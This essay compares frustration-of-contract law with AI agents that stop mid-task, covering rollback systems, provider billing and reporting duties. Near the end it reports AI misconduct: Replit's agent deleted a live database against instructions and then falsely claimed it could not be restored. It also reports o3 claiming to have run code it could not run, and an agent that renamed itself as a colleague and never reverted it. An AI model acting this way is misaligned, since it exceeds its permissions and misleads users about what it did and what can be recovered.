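The owner has also lost the £7,000 worth of work in the fire, and under monthly payments he has paid for most of it. He may accept that if he has insured the building. Construction contracts often specify who must insure the work, and if they do, a dispute about restitution may decide only which insurer pays. People who accept *Chandler* together with monthly payments and an insurance clause have not shown that they would accept it on its own.

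The legal scholars Kraus and Scott argue that commercially sophisticated parties would prefer a default under which courts strictly enforce their formal terms. If so, that is a good reason to respect what such parties write, but they also least need the law to fill gaps for them. The apprentice's father in *Whincup v Hughes* is a more typical user of a default rule.

So Atkin LJ was wrong to doubt that any two business people would choose the rule. But most people who pay a large part of the price long before they receive anything may well not choose it, and Goldberg's contracts do not show otherwise.

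### Giving the risk to the party who can bear it best

An economic approach might avoid guessing what the parties would have wanted. Posner and Rosenfield's *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (1977) would place the risk on the superior risk bearer, the party who could have prevented the event or insured against it at the lower cost. Insurance here includes spreading an occasional loss over many contracts. Under this approach, a party who cannot perform should pay damages if it was the superior risk bearer, and the court should excuse it if the other party was.

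This test is for deciding whether to excuse someone, but if it is extended to deciding who bears the loss, it gives little support to a rule based on the date of payment. In *Appleby v Myers* the fire started on premises that Myers owned, and he was probably better placed to guard against it and to insure the building. In a case about repairs to a fire-damaged house, the Georgia Court of Appeals (1980) quoted a related point from *Corbin on Contracts*, a leading American treatise, that materials and labour become the owner's property as the contractor builds them in, and raise the building's value for insurance as well as for sale.

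Appleby's firm nevertheless bore the loss of its work, because Myers had agreed to pay at the end. If he had paid the whole £459 at the start, he would have borne the loss under *Chandler*. The date of payment would not have affected either side's ability to prevent a fire.

The better risk bearer in *Fibrosa* is harder to identify. Fairbairn knew how far its work had gone and whether it could sell the machines to someone else. Fibrosa may have known more about conditions in Poland, though by July 1939 people in Leeds also knew of the danger of war. The answer does not depend on whether Fibrosa had paid £1,000, £1,600 or nothing.

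The best defence of the rule is that parties may choose the payment date with the risk in mind. With advance freight, for example, the early payment reflected an agreement about who would bear the loss. The parties probably know better than a judge which of them can insure more cheaply. This defence is good in trades with a settled custom, but elsewhere an early payment may only mean that the seller needed cash or wanted proof that the buyer was serious.

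Businesses have shown little interest in Posner and Rosenfield's superior-risk-bearer test. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a study by Benoliel of contracts between sophisticated firms. Most of the firms had left the traditional rule on impossibility in place, and none of the others had explicitly adopted the test. The reviewer infers that firms seem happy with the traditional rule despite its vagueness, but some may just not have thought the point worth negotiating.

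### Stopping at Fibrosa

Someone could reject *Chandler* and still think Parliament should have left the common law alone after *Fibrosa*. The rule after *Fibrosa* is still fairly simple, because nobody has to examine the seller's accounts or decide on a just sum. A seller who wants a deposit to cover its expenses can say in the contract that the deposit is not refundable.

The idea of an information-forcing default strengthens this case. The seller often writes the terms and meets the same risk in every sale. If the law requires a refund, a seller who wants to keep the money has to write "non-refundable" in the terms, where the buyer can read it and perhaps go elsewhere. If the law lets the seller keep the money, the seller can stay quiet, and only a buyer who already knows the rule will ask for a different one. *Fibrosa* is therefore the better default where the buyer is less informed.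 The argument is weaker when a large company orders from a small workshop on the company's own printed terms.

*An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse* (Johnston, 2025) shows that courts rarely excused parties from their contracts because of COVID-19 business restrictions, and that when they did, they relied on a force majeure clause rather than a default doctrine. If so few contracts reach the question of who bears the loss, an elaborate scheme for dividing it may not be worth having, but a vague statute would not do much harm either.

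Givati (2024) casts some doubt on the value of certainty. The American law of excuse was extremely vague during the pandemic, but parties mostly renegotiated their contracts instead of suing. Uncertainty can encourage compromise, since neither side can be confident of winning. A clear rule may discourage compromise by whoever is holding the money. Fairbairn, which held the £1,000 and was supported by *Chandler*, offered only to reconsider the matter after the war. But businesses in the pandemic also had ordinary reasons to help their customers survive, so it is hard to tell how much the vagueness contributed to renegotiation.

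The main weakness of stopping at *Fibrosa* is that the refund is all or nothing, which makes the rule less simple than it looks once the seller has delivered something. A court could fix this by ordering the partial refund that Cunnington favours. It would have to value what the seller delivered, but it could ignore the seller's expenses.

That seems a reasonable default for parties who haven't written their own rule, although the seller still bears the cost of work it never delivered. Sellers who expect to spend heavily before delivery can bargain for a final payment, or for smaller payments as they deliver the work, so that neither side has much to lose when the contract ends.

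## What an AI agent's stop leaves behind in the world

Half-finished work is a problem with AI agents as well as builders. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things. In a typical agent, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) chooses an action, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. If the agent stops after forty actions, the effects of all forty remain.

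A stop that does nothing about those effects is a clean halt, although what it leaves behind can be quite a mess.

### How far the comparison with contract goes

Like discharge, a clean halt prevents further action without undoing what has already been done. If an agent books a flight and then stops because the hotel has closed, the traveller still has to pay for the flight, just as Chandler did not get his £100 back when the King fell ill.

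An instruction to an agent is not a contract. A company that tells an agent to move its files has promised the agent nothing, and the agent has no money or property of its own, so a court could not divide a loss between them. The rule that the loss lies where it falls at least protects someone who wants to keep what he holds, but an agent acts for its user, who gains nothing from files left half moved. Software also keeps running until something stops it, whereas a frustrated contract ends automatically.

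The most important practical difference is that an agent can often still repair things. The builders in *Appleby v Myers* could do nothing about the fire, but an agent that has stopped moving files may still have its passwords and a list of every file it moved. It is less clear whether the agent should use them, because a repair is a further action, and someone who stops an agent because it is damaging data probably doesn't want it to start a second round of changes.

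The user's instruction usually doesn't cover the point. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the goals people give AI systems to incomplete contracts, which do not provide for every situation. In one example, a robot has to carry boxes across a room with a vase in the way. A human worker would walk round the vase even if nobody had mentioned it, because she knows what employers expect and how the law would treat a broken vase. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes has no such reason to avoid it. The paper concludes that AI systems need some way to draw on the norms people use to fill gaps, since nobody can write a complete instruction. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models.

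Some of the gap can be filled in advance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "task contract" that sets out the goal, the conditions that must stay true throughout, the actions the agent may take and its budget. The paper examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and estimates that fixing such a contract at the start would have addressed the fault in 64 of them. The estimate relies on a language model's judgments, and nobody reran the agents with such contracts in place.

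A court has the advantage of filling a contract's gaps after the event. Blackburn J decided what the music-hall agreement meant nearly two years after the fire, but when an agent stops, it has to decide right then what its instruction implies.

### An agent that stops at record 6,000

Suppose a company tells an agent to move 10,000 customer records from its old database to a new system run by an outside supplier. The agent copies each record, checks the copy and deletes the original. It also emails customers in batches to say their account has moved, with a link to the new login page. After 6,000 records the supplier withdraws the new system, and the agent stops. By then it has emailed 2,500 of the 6,000 customers whose records it has moved.

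The other 4,000 customers have noticed nothing, and their records are still in the old database. Of the 6,000 who have no record there, 2,500 have an email with a link to a page that no longer works, and 3,500 have heard nothing.

| Effect | Type | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 deleted originals, if a copy survives in a backup or the supplier still allows downloads | Can be restored | Put the records back, with any changes customers have made since the move |
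| 2,500 emails | Can only be offset | Send a correction |
| 6,000 copies on the supplier's computers | Can only be offset | Ask the supplier to delete them, usually without being able to check |
| Any deleted record with no surviving copy | Permanent | Ask the customer for the details again and start a new record |
| Whatever customers did because of the email | Permanent | Apologise, and perhaps compensate them |

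Even restoring the records takes some care. If the company uses last night's backup, a customer who changed her address in the new system this morning loses the change, and her next order goes to her old house. If the company restores the whole database instead of just the 6,000 missing records, it also wipes out today's changes to the 4,000 records that never moved.

A correction can't undo all the effects of the first email either. Some customers won't open the correction, and some will suspect a scam because they got two contradictory messages about a login page. Others may have already acted on the first email. One might have failed to log in, missed a renewal date and lost a discount, which the correction won't restore.

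Most of this damage comes from the order in which the agent worked. If it had copied all 10,000 records before deleting any, and emailed nobody until the end, the same withdrawal at the same point would have left the company with a complete database and no confused customers. Only the 6,000 copies at the supplier would have been left over. Henry lost £25 instead of £75 because of the date he happened to put in a letter, and this company's loss depends just as heavily on the order of the agent's steps, which probably nobody thought about.

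### Checkpoints, rollback and compensating actions

Rollback restores a system to a state recorded earlier, called a checkpoint. The software saves a copy of the data, or records each later change along with the old value, and puts the old values back if something goes wrong. Databases have long done this for short groups of operations called transactions, in which either every operation takes effect or none does. In a bank transfer, for example, the database takes £50 from one account only if it also adds £50 to the other.

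This works badly for long jobs because a database normally locks the data a transaction is using so that nobody else can change it. Locking every customer record for six hours would stop the company's business.

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative that they called a saga. It splits a long job into short transactions and gives each one a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one. Suppose a saga books a flight, then a hotel, then a car:

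1. It books the flight and saves the booking reference. The compensating action is to cancel that booking.
2. It books the hotel and saves that reference too.
3. It tries to book a car, and fails.
4. It cancels the hotel, then the flight.

The compensating actions run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If they all succeed, the customer ends up with either a whole trip or no trip.

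Undoing a saga's steps may not restore the world to how it was. Other people can see the flight booking before the saga has finished, so another traveller who found the plane full may have bought a ticket elsewhere. Cancelling the seat doesn't bring him back, and the airline may charge a fee. A transaction avoids the first problem by hiding its unfinished work, but it can't hide an email or a booking with another company.

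In an ordinary saga, a programmer writes the steps and their compensating actions beforehand. An agent picks its steps as it goes, so nobody knows in advance what it will have to undo. Several systems published in 2026 try to deal with this.

### Cancelling what an agent has done

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves most of the job of undoing actions from the agent's language model to separate software. This software logs every action the agent takes, with its inputs and result. If an action fails for a temporary reason, such as a busy server, RAC waits and tries again. If the failure persists, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job. If that fails too, it goes back through the log and runs a compensating action for each completed step. It then updates the text the agent works from with an account of what happened.

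RAC has to match actions with the actions that undo them, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". A developer can list these pairs, or the maker of a tool can include them in the tool's description. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to work out the pairs and find the right booking reference.

In the three most relevant tests, something goes wrong that the instructions did not mention. The table shows how many of three runs each system handled correctly. SagaLLM is an earlier system that uses a language model to plan the whole task in advance, including its compensating actions.

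| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with instructions on recovery | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down for a while | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book three people's flights, where the third booking always fails and the agent must cancel the first two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Those runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model. With the stronger GPT-5.4, the ordinary agent also handled the permanent breakdown every time, so RAC had no advantage on that task. Cancelling two flights is about as simple as a rollback gets, but no system managed it in any run with GPT-5.4, including RAC, which had succeeded twice with the weaker model. Perera and colleagues suspect hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. Three runs are too few to show much, and newer models may do better.

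Too many recovery attempts can also be a problem. When the researchers removed SagaLLM's limits for the permanent-breakdown task, it kept replanning and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it gave up.

On an easier test of customer-service work, RAC succeeded in 97 per cent of airline tasks (against 82 per cent for the ordinary agent), 100 per cent of retail tasks (against 90) and 99 per cent of telecoms tasks (against 45). Handing the customer to a human without leaving side effects also counted as success.

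RAC's main weakness is that it treats a tool as having no side effects if it finds no compensating action for it. The researchers defend this with the example of a command that prints text, because a system that refused to print without an "unprint" would be useless. But sending an email has no obvious opposite either. In the record-moving case, RAC might put back the records and do nothing about the 2,500 emails, unless someone had set up a correction as the compensating action.

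*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its system sits between the agent and an outside service and rejects any request that it can't make reversible. A similar system for email would have refused to send the 2,500 messages. That is safer, but it rules out a lot of ordinary work. Asking the user before an action with no known undo seems a better default than either, and Perera and colleagues mention it as something to explore.

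For databases, Planarian handles the problem of deleted originals well. When the agent asks to delete or change some rows, Planarian does three things in a single transaction:

1. It saves the old contents of the rows.
2. It carries out the agent's request.
3. It records which rows the request affected.

To roll back, it goes through the requests in reverse order, restoring old values and removing rows the agent added. At the same time, it restores the agent's own files and running programs from snapshots it has taken. Restoring only one side can cause errors. For example, if the agent keeps a local list of moved records and only that list goes back to record 5,000, the list will be wrong about a thousand records that are no longer in the old database.

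Taking a snapshot after every request and then rolling back added only about 3 per cent to the total time on 50 database tasks. Most of the snapshots ran while the agent was waiting for its language model to reply. But the published result for this test covers speed, and doesn't show how reliably Planarian would recover from an agent's mistakes in a database that other people were also using. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else's actions affect the data the agent can see or change. That assumption would often be false for a company's live customer records. If a clerk corrects a phone number after the agent has edited the same row, restoring the old row removes the clerk's correction too.

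### Rewinding the agent along with its files

An agent also has to keep track of what it has undone, because after a rollback the text its language model works from may still describe files that no longer exist.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves that text and the agent's working folder together each time the model makes a decision. The agent can choose an earlier point and restore both to it, taking back a note it has written about what it tried and why that failed.

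They tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. When an agent submitted its work, a checking program reported the first requirement it had missed. With GPT-5.4, agents that carried on from where they were completed 62.2 per cent of the tasks. Agents that started again from scratch, with notes on their past failures, completed 78.0 per cent, and agents that could rewind completed 87.8 per cent. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini improved from 33.7 to 51.2 per cent with rewinding, but the advantage of rewinding over starting again was not statistically significant for that model.

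Partial rewinding did much worse. Rewinding only GPT-5.4's text, while leaving the files as they were, reduced success to 43.9 per cent, well below the rate for agents that never rewound. Rewinding only the files resulted in 65.9 per cent success. An agent seems to be worse off when it has lost track of its own changes than when it has to work with them.

One of the tasks shows the difference between restoring something and offsetting its loss. An agent had to repair software for reading astronomical images and leave six deliberately broken test files untouched. It ran a command with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. The agent that carried on made new broken files, which the software correctly rejected, but it failed the requirement to leave the files untouched because these were not the originals. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the command,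 recovered the originals and kept its earlier repairs.

AgentRewind restores only the working folder. It doesn't reverse network requests or anything the agent has done through an outside service, so in the record-moving case it wouldn't bring back the deleted records or the emails. It also relied on the checking program to alert the agent to problems, and few users have such a program.

Another question is how far back to go. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model looks for the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle is gone, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. It also treats anything the agent saw after that checkpoint as history that may need rechecking, which is sensible because a note that customer 5,412's record is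 safe in the new system may be false after a rollback.

When the supplier has withdrawn the new system, the agent can't finish by going back to any checkpoint, whether at record 5,900 or record 1. The purpose of a rollback is then to leave the company with a working database. AgentRewind and the method of Yu and colleagues are instead designed to complete the task on a later attempt. RAC's flight-booking test is closer to the case of an agent that has stopped for good, and it is the test on which every system did badly.

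### When the repair fails

A compensating action can itself fail. The hotel may refuse to cancel, or the old database may reject the returning records because someone has reused their customer numbers. In RAC's published procedure, when a compensating action fails, the rollback ends with an error report to the user. The rollback undoes the latest step first, so the earliest steps may remain in place. If an agent booked a flight, a hotel and a car in that order, a refusal by the hotel could leave the traveller with both the hotel and the flight.

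An agent that resumes from a checkpoint may also repeat an action. Ordinary software guards against this by attaching a unique label to each request, so that a bank can recognise a duplicate payment request and ignore it. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes the request afresh each time. The second version may differ enough that the label no longer matches, and the bank pays twice.

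Other people's reliance is harder still to deal with. Suppose the company's accounts team used the new system to send out 400 invoices before the supplier withdrew it. Restoring the records doesn't recall the invoices, and may leave the old database with no trace of them. Contract law has a similar difficulty with reliance expenditure. But a court knows who the two parties are, while an agent often can't tell who has read its files or acted on its messages.

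Even an agent that can repair something may not try to. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company's chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and then spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. It never changed the name back, although it had the permissions to do so.

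In 34 of the study's 95 failed runs, an attempt to correct course followed the error, but none completely removed it. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have made the same mistake. These figures come from question-answering and programming tasks in which agents hardly touched anything outside their test environment, so they are weak evidence of how well agents clean up emails, payments or shared databases.

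Research on what an AI agent leaves behind when it stops seems to be thin. For *Always-On Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. They found much more work on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

### What developers tell their agents

Since repair is so unreliable, it makes sense that developers concentrate on what an agent does before it acts. Anthropic has told its Claude models to raise concerns before they begin a task, if they can, instead of abandoning it partway through. It compares this to a surgeon, who should turn down an operation he has doubts about rather than stop in the middle. It reasons that an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting.

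This is good advice when the problem is visible at the start, but it doesn't help much with the customer records, because nobody had doubts until the supplier withdrew the system, and by then the agent could not finish either.

Anthropic's guidance on destructive actions fits this case better. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, the company asks Claude to be especially cautious before such actions, because a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then. It also suggests that on long tasks Claude look for ways to make its choices clear and reversible, so that it can keep working while it waits for an answer. The right time for this agent to check was just before the first deletion. It could have asked whether to keep the originals until all 10,000 records had moved, and kept copying while it waited.

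OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for its models' behavior, takes a similar approach. An agent should stay within a scope of work the user has agreed to, prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and pause for approval if it is unsure whether a side effect is acceptable. Since September 2025, each agreed scope has also had to include a time limit. When the limit passes without renewal, the agent must stop causing side effects, except those strictly necessary for a graceful shutdown.

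That exception allows for cases where a clean halt is not the best way to stop, but it doesn't specify how much an agent may tidy up. If the agent has copied record 6,001 and is halfway through deleting the original, finishing or reversing that step is surely part of a graceful shutdown. Putting back 6,000 records is a much larger job and could overwrite changes customers have made since. Most companies would want to decide for themselves whether to write to 2,500 people in their name for the second time in a day. Unless instructed otherwise, the agent should probably leave the record it is working on in a consistent state, keep its log and any surviving copies, and let the user decide about the rest.

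## Who bears the cost of an AI agent's unfinished task

The company with 6,000 stranded records also has costs from the agent's work. Suppose the agent had run up $180 in AI model charges by the time it stopped. Before moving any records, it had also paid another firm $1,200 for a non-refundable one-year licence to a program that converts old records into the new format.

The company has a contract with the provider, the business that runs the model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It may also have contracts with outsiders, such as the seller of the licence. The agent itself can't bear any of the cost, so the loss has to fall on the company, the provider or an outsider. (In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else, called the principal. An AI agent is not one, despite the name.)

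### Why the provider's contract carries on

The withdrawal of the new system made it impossible to finish moving the records, but moving them was the company's own project. The provider had only agreed to supply access to a model, which the company can still use for other work. The provider is like the cabman in the example from *Krell v Henry*, who agrees to drive a passenger to Epsom and whose contract stands even if there is no race.

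The answer could be different if someone had agreed to do the whole job. Suppose a consultancy had promised to use agents to move 10,000 records into that particular system. The consultancy could not perform once the supplier withdrew the system, so its contract might well be frustrated. If its fee was due only on completion, it would be in much the same position as Appleby's firm.

Providers' terms also leave little room for frustration, because they already cover many of the likely events. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic can suspend a business customer's access if the law prohibits the service, if providing it would become materially more expensive, or if one of Anthropic's vendors cuts it off. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give notice and restore access, but accepts no liability for the consequences, including lost data. The suspension clause doesn't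 mention refunds. The customer remains responsible for the fees its account has incurred, even after the contract ends.

Irish law governs these terms for customers in the UK. If an event the terms don't cover frustrated the contract, the 1943 Act would not apply, and Ireland appears to have no equivalent. A British company could then have to argue total failure of consideration, as Fibrosa did.

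### Responses that stop halfway

Providers commonly charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. They count both the tokens the customer sends (the input) and the tokens the model writes (the output). An agent makes many separate requests, often sending much of the task's history each time, so the charges build up whether or not it ever finishes. Stopping doesn't reverse them. OpenAI's *Canceling API pay-as-you-go service* confirms that a customer who cancels gets no refund of charges already accrued that month. (An API is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.)

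The old common-law rule gave the same result, but the provider has a better case than Webster had. Chandler owed Webster £141 15s, although he had received nothing, because a letter made payment due before the contract was frustrated. Token charges are for work the model has already done, like the instalments owed to the dead engineer in *Stubbs v Holywell Railway*. The company complains that this work is no longer useful to it.

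That complaint is stronger when the provider itself cuts off a response. Anthropic runs safety classifiers, programs that check requests and responses and can stop the model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* and its billing guide, *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, together give these rules:

| What happens | Does Anthropic charge? |
|---|---|
| The request fails with an error | No |
| The customer's own software disconnects during a request that was on track to succeed | Yes |
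| A classifier stops the request before any output, because of possible cyber harm or general harms | No |
| A classifier stops the request before any output, because of biological harm, help to competing AI models, or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning | Yes |
| A classifier stops the response partway through | Yes, for the input and the output so far |

To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some refusals that produce no output. It chose the categories where, as of September 2026, it finds few false alarms. A biologist whose request sets off a false alarm still has to pay.

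The billing guide's statement that Anthropic charges only for "successful API calls and completed tasks" would hardly help the company get its $180 back. It sounds like payment by results, but a refusal technically counts as a successful call, and moving 6,000 records takes many calls that each succeed individually.

Customers pay for the partial output from a refusal, although Anthropic advises them to discard it. Sometimes they never see it. A customer can arrange for a second model to retry a refused request automatically. If the customer has asked for each response in one piece and the first model stops partway, Anthropic returns only the second model's answer but charges for both attempts. The charge for the first attempt looks rather like Fibrosa's £1,000, because the customer paid for a response and received none of it. Anthropic could reply that the customer did get an answer, and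 that the billing rules put this cost on the customer. The sums are usually too small for anyone to test the point in court.

Other providers have some similar rules. According to a possibly outdated copy of Google's billing FAQ hosted by Apidog, Google did not charge for tokens when a request failed with a standard error, but the request still counted towards the customer's quota.

Under OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*, a confirmed failure of OpenAI's service may entitle a customer to a refund of unused credits. OpenAI will review used credits only for a billing error or unauthorised use, unless the law or a contract requires more. So if the service fails after an agent has used 80 of 100 credits, the user may recover the remaining 20 but probably not the 80. The balance can also go below zero if other work uses it up before a running task finishes,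 in which case the next purchase goes towards the shortfall first.

### When the model itself disappears

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Any agent partway through a job on Fable 5 had to stop or change to another model.

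A government order that makes performance illegal is a classic frustrating event. But this one probably would not have frustrated most customers' contracts, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, with Fable 5 returning the next day. A customer who had subscribed in May was a little like Hutton, who could still take his steamer round the fleet. Customers who had upgraded on 10 June just to use Fable 5 could more plausibly compare themselves to Henry, who had hired rooms in Pall Mall, particularly if the upgrade lasted only a month.

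Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) apologised for the disruption but did not mention refunds, though some followed. *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, from Vietnam's VTC News, described emails offering a proportionate refund to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June. The account relies partly on posts by users, some of whom were still waiting for their money. Customers in the EU reportedly did better by using their right to cancel a digital service within 14 days. A Chinese report, 新智元's *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026), added that many people who had paid $220 could get only half back.

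A proportionate refund gives the customer more than *Chandler* would have, and avoids the all-or-nothing result in *Fibrosa*. It is close to what Cunnington would like courts to order. But it covers only the price of the plan, and Anthropic's business terms exclude liability for the cost of a job that an agent left half done.

Businesses that had prepaid for API credits were in a weaker position under the written terms. Anthropic treats these credits as non-refundable and lets them expire after a year, as does OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers could still spend theirs on other models. If a provider permanently lost every model, a customer with $5,000 of unused credit would receive nothing for it. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) allow refunds "where required by law", but that may not help much, because *Fibrosa* does not require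 a refund of a payment that both sides agreed was final. Consumer legislation is more likely to require a refund.

### The $180 under different ways of charging

The table compares six ways of paying to move 10,000 records, assuming the full job would have cost $300. Where the table refers to credit or an advance, the company has paid the $300 upfront.

| How the company pays | The $180 used before the stop | The other $120 |
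|---|---|---|
| By usage, on a monthly invoice | Company pays | Never falls due |
| By usage, from non-refundable credit | Company pays | Company can spend it on other work within a year |
| By usage, from credit that is refundable while unused | Company pays | Provider returns it |
| 3 cents for each record moved | Company pays | Never falls due |
| $300 when all the records have moved | Provider bears it | Never falls due |
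| $300 in advance, refundable in full if the job fails | Provider bears it | Provider returns it |

In each row, the company bears the $1,200 for the licence, because it paid that money to a third party. A provider that charges for results might buy the licence itself and include it in its price. It would then lose the $1,200 as well as the $180.

If the company pays by usage, it bears the cost of the abandoned run, as the promoters in *Taylor v Caldwell* bore their £58 of expenses under the old rule. A fee due only on completion is an entire obligation, so the provider earns nothing for an unfinished task. The full refund in the last row most resembles *Fibrosa*, with the provider in Fairbairn's position. The refund of unused credit is closer to the turpentine buyer's refund for the unfilled casks.

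The fourth row is the least satisfactory for the company, which pays for 6,000 successful moves even though each one left a customer worse off. Charging by the record is fairer than charging by the token only if each moved record is useful without the others.

A provider that bears the cost of failures will include it in the price. If the provider's costs equal these usage prices and one job in ten fails after $180 of usage, nine completed jobs at $300 each and one failed job cost $2,880 in total. Only the nine customers whose jobs were completed pay, so the provider must charge each of them $320 to break even. A company that runs hundreds of jobs might prefer to pay $300 for each completed job and bear the cost of its own failures, while a company with a single job might reasonably pay the extra $20.

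The two sides also need to agree on what counts as finished. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has charged 99 cents for each query its agent resolves, and has counted some queries as resolved when the customer left without asking for more help. Some of those customers will have given up rather than found their answer. If a provider charges by usage instead, it earns more when its agent does unnecessary work.

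### Purchases the agent made before it stopped

The company usually can't avoid the contract by arguing that nobody there agreed to buy the licence. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract for its user even if no human knew about or reviewed what it did. English law has no equivalent, but courts there ask what a reasonable person in the seller's position would have understood. A seller who receives an ordinary order with valid payment details would understand that the company was buying a licence.

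UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, published a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024, which countries may adopt. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. But the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

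The leading case on a purchase gone wrong is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the deals the next day, and B2C2, which had profited greatly from them, sued. Quoine argued that the traders on the losing side had made a mistake. A mistake of that kind releases one side only if the other side knew about it. Because programs have no knowledge, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program. They found that he had not been taking advantage of anyone's mistake and upheld the deals. Lord Mance dissented, reasoning that any sensible trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something was wrong.

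The licence is an easier case than that, since $1,200 was the ordinary price. Even if the company had told its agent not to spend more than $500, the seller had no way of knowing. The withdrawal of the new system doesn't frustrate the sale either, because the seller has supplied a working program and the company might still use it on other records.

*Quoine* is a less certain guide when an agent chooses its own purchases. The programs in that case followed fixed rules, so it made some sense to look at what the programmer had in mind. Nobody who built the company's agent thought about this licence, and courts have hardly begun to deal with such purchases.

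An agent's messages can also cost its user money. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The customer who missed a renewal date because of the company's email about the new login page might have a similar complaint. The company would find it hard to pass either cost on to the provider. Anthropic, for example, makes business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and excludes liability for indirect losses.

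### What the user has to be told

The company can't cancel a licence or correct an email that it doesn't know about. The legal duties that a human agent owes to a principal are a good model for what the company needs to be told.

An agent has a duty to inform. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary, the agent must make reasonable efforts to tell the principal facts that the principal would want to have or that matter to the agent's work. The agent also has a duty to account, so it must keep records of the money and property it handles for the principal and show those records to the principal.

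In England, *Yasuda v Orion* (1995) shows why these duties matter most when an agency ends. An insurance company had let underwriting agents write policies in its name. After the agency ended, the two sides disagreed about whether the insurer could still inspect the agents' records, and Colman J held that it could. The agents had been able to bind the insurer to contracts with third parties, and it needed to know what those contracts were. The duty therefore outlasted the agency, much as an arbitration clause outlasts the duty to perform a contract.

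An AI agent that can make purchases puts its user in the same position. A useful report on the customer records might contain the following:

- Done: moved 6,000 records and deleted the originals, emailed 2,500 customers, and bought one licence.
- Not done: 4,000 records remain in the old database. Nobody has written to the other 3,500 customers whose records have moved, or sent a correction to the first 2,500.
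- Owed: $180 to the provider. The $1,200 for the licence has gone, and the licence renews next June unless the company cancels it.
- Uncertain: the last deletion may or may not have gone through.
- Pressing: the supplier will wipe its computers on Friday at noon. The company must download its 6,000 records before then or decide to rely on its backup.

The Friday deadline should come first, because a long and accurate account of the first 6,000 moves would be little use to a manager who stopped reading before she reached the deadline.

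A principal can sue a human agent who hides a purchase, or refuse to pay his commission, but neither threat deters an AI agent, so the developer has to build in the reporting. A human agent can also explain later what he was doing, whereas an AI agent's model may no longer have the early part of a long task in the text it works from, and can fill the gap with a plausible guess. An agent that stops because its provider has switched off the model can't write a report at all. Ordinary software outside the model should therefore keep the record of actions and payments and send it to the user when the agent stops.

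### How accurate agents' own accounts are

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. The false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a more trusting user would have given up on recoverable data.

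Tests also provide some evidence, though on models that companies have since replaced. In April 2025 the research group Transluce found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run computer code that it had no means of running. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it published a test that asked questions about images but left the images out. o3 still gave confident answers 86.7 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for GPT-5. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI judged 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's reasoning responses to be deceptive, which could include claiming to have done something the model had not.

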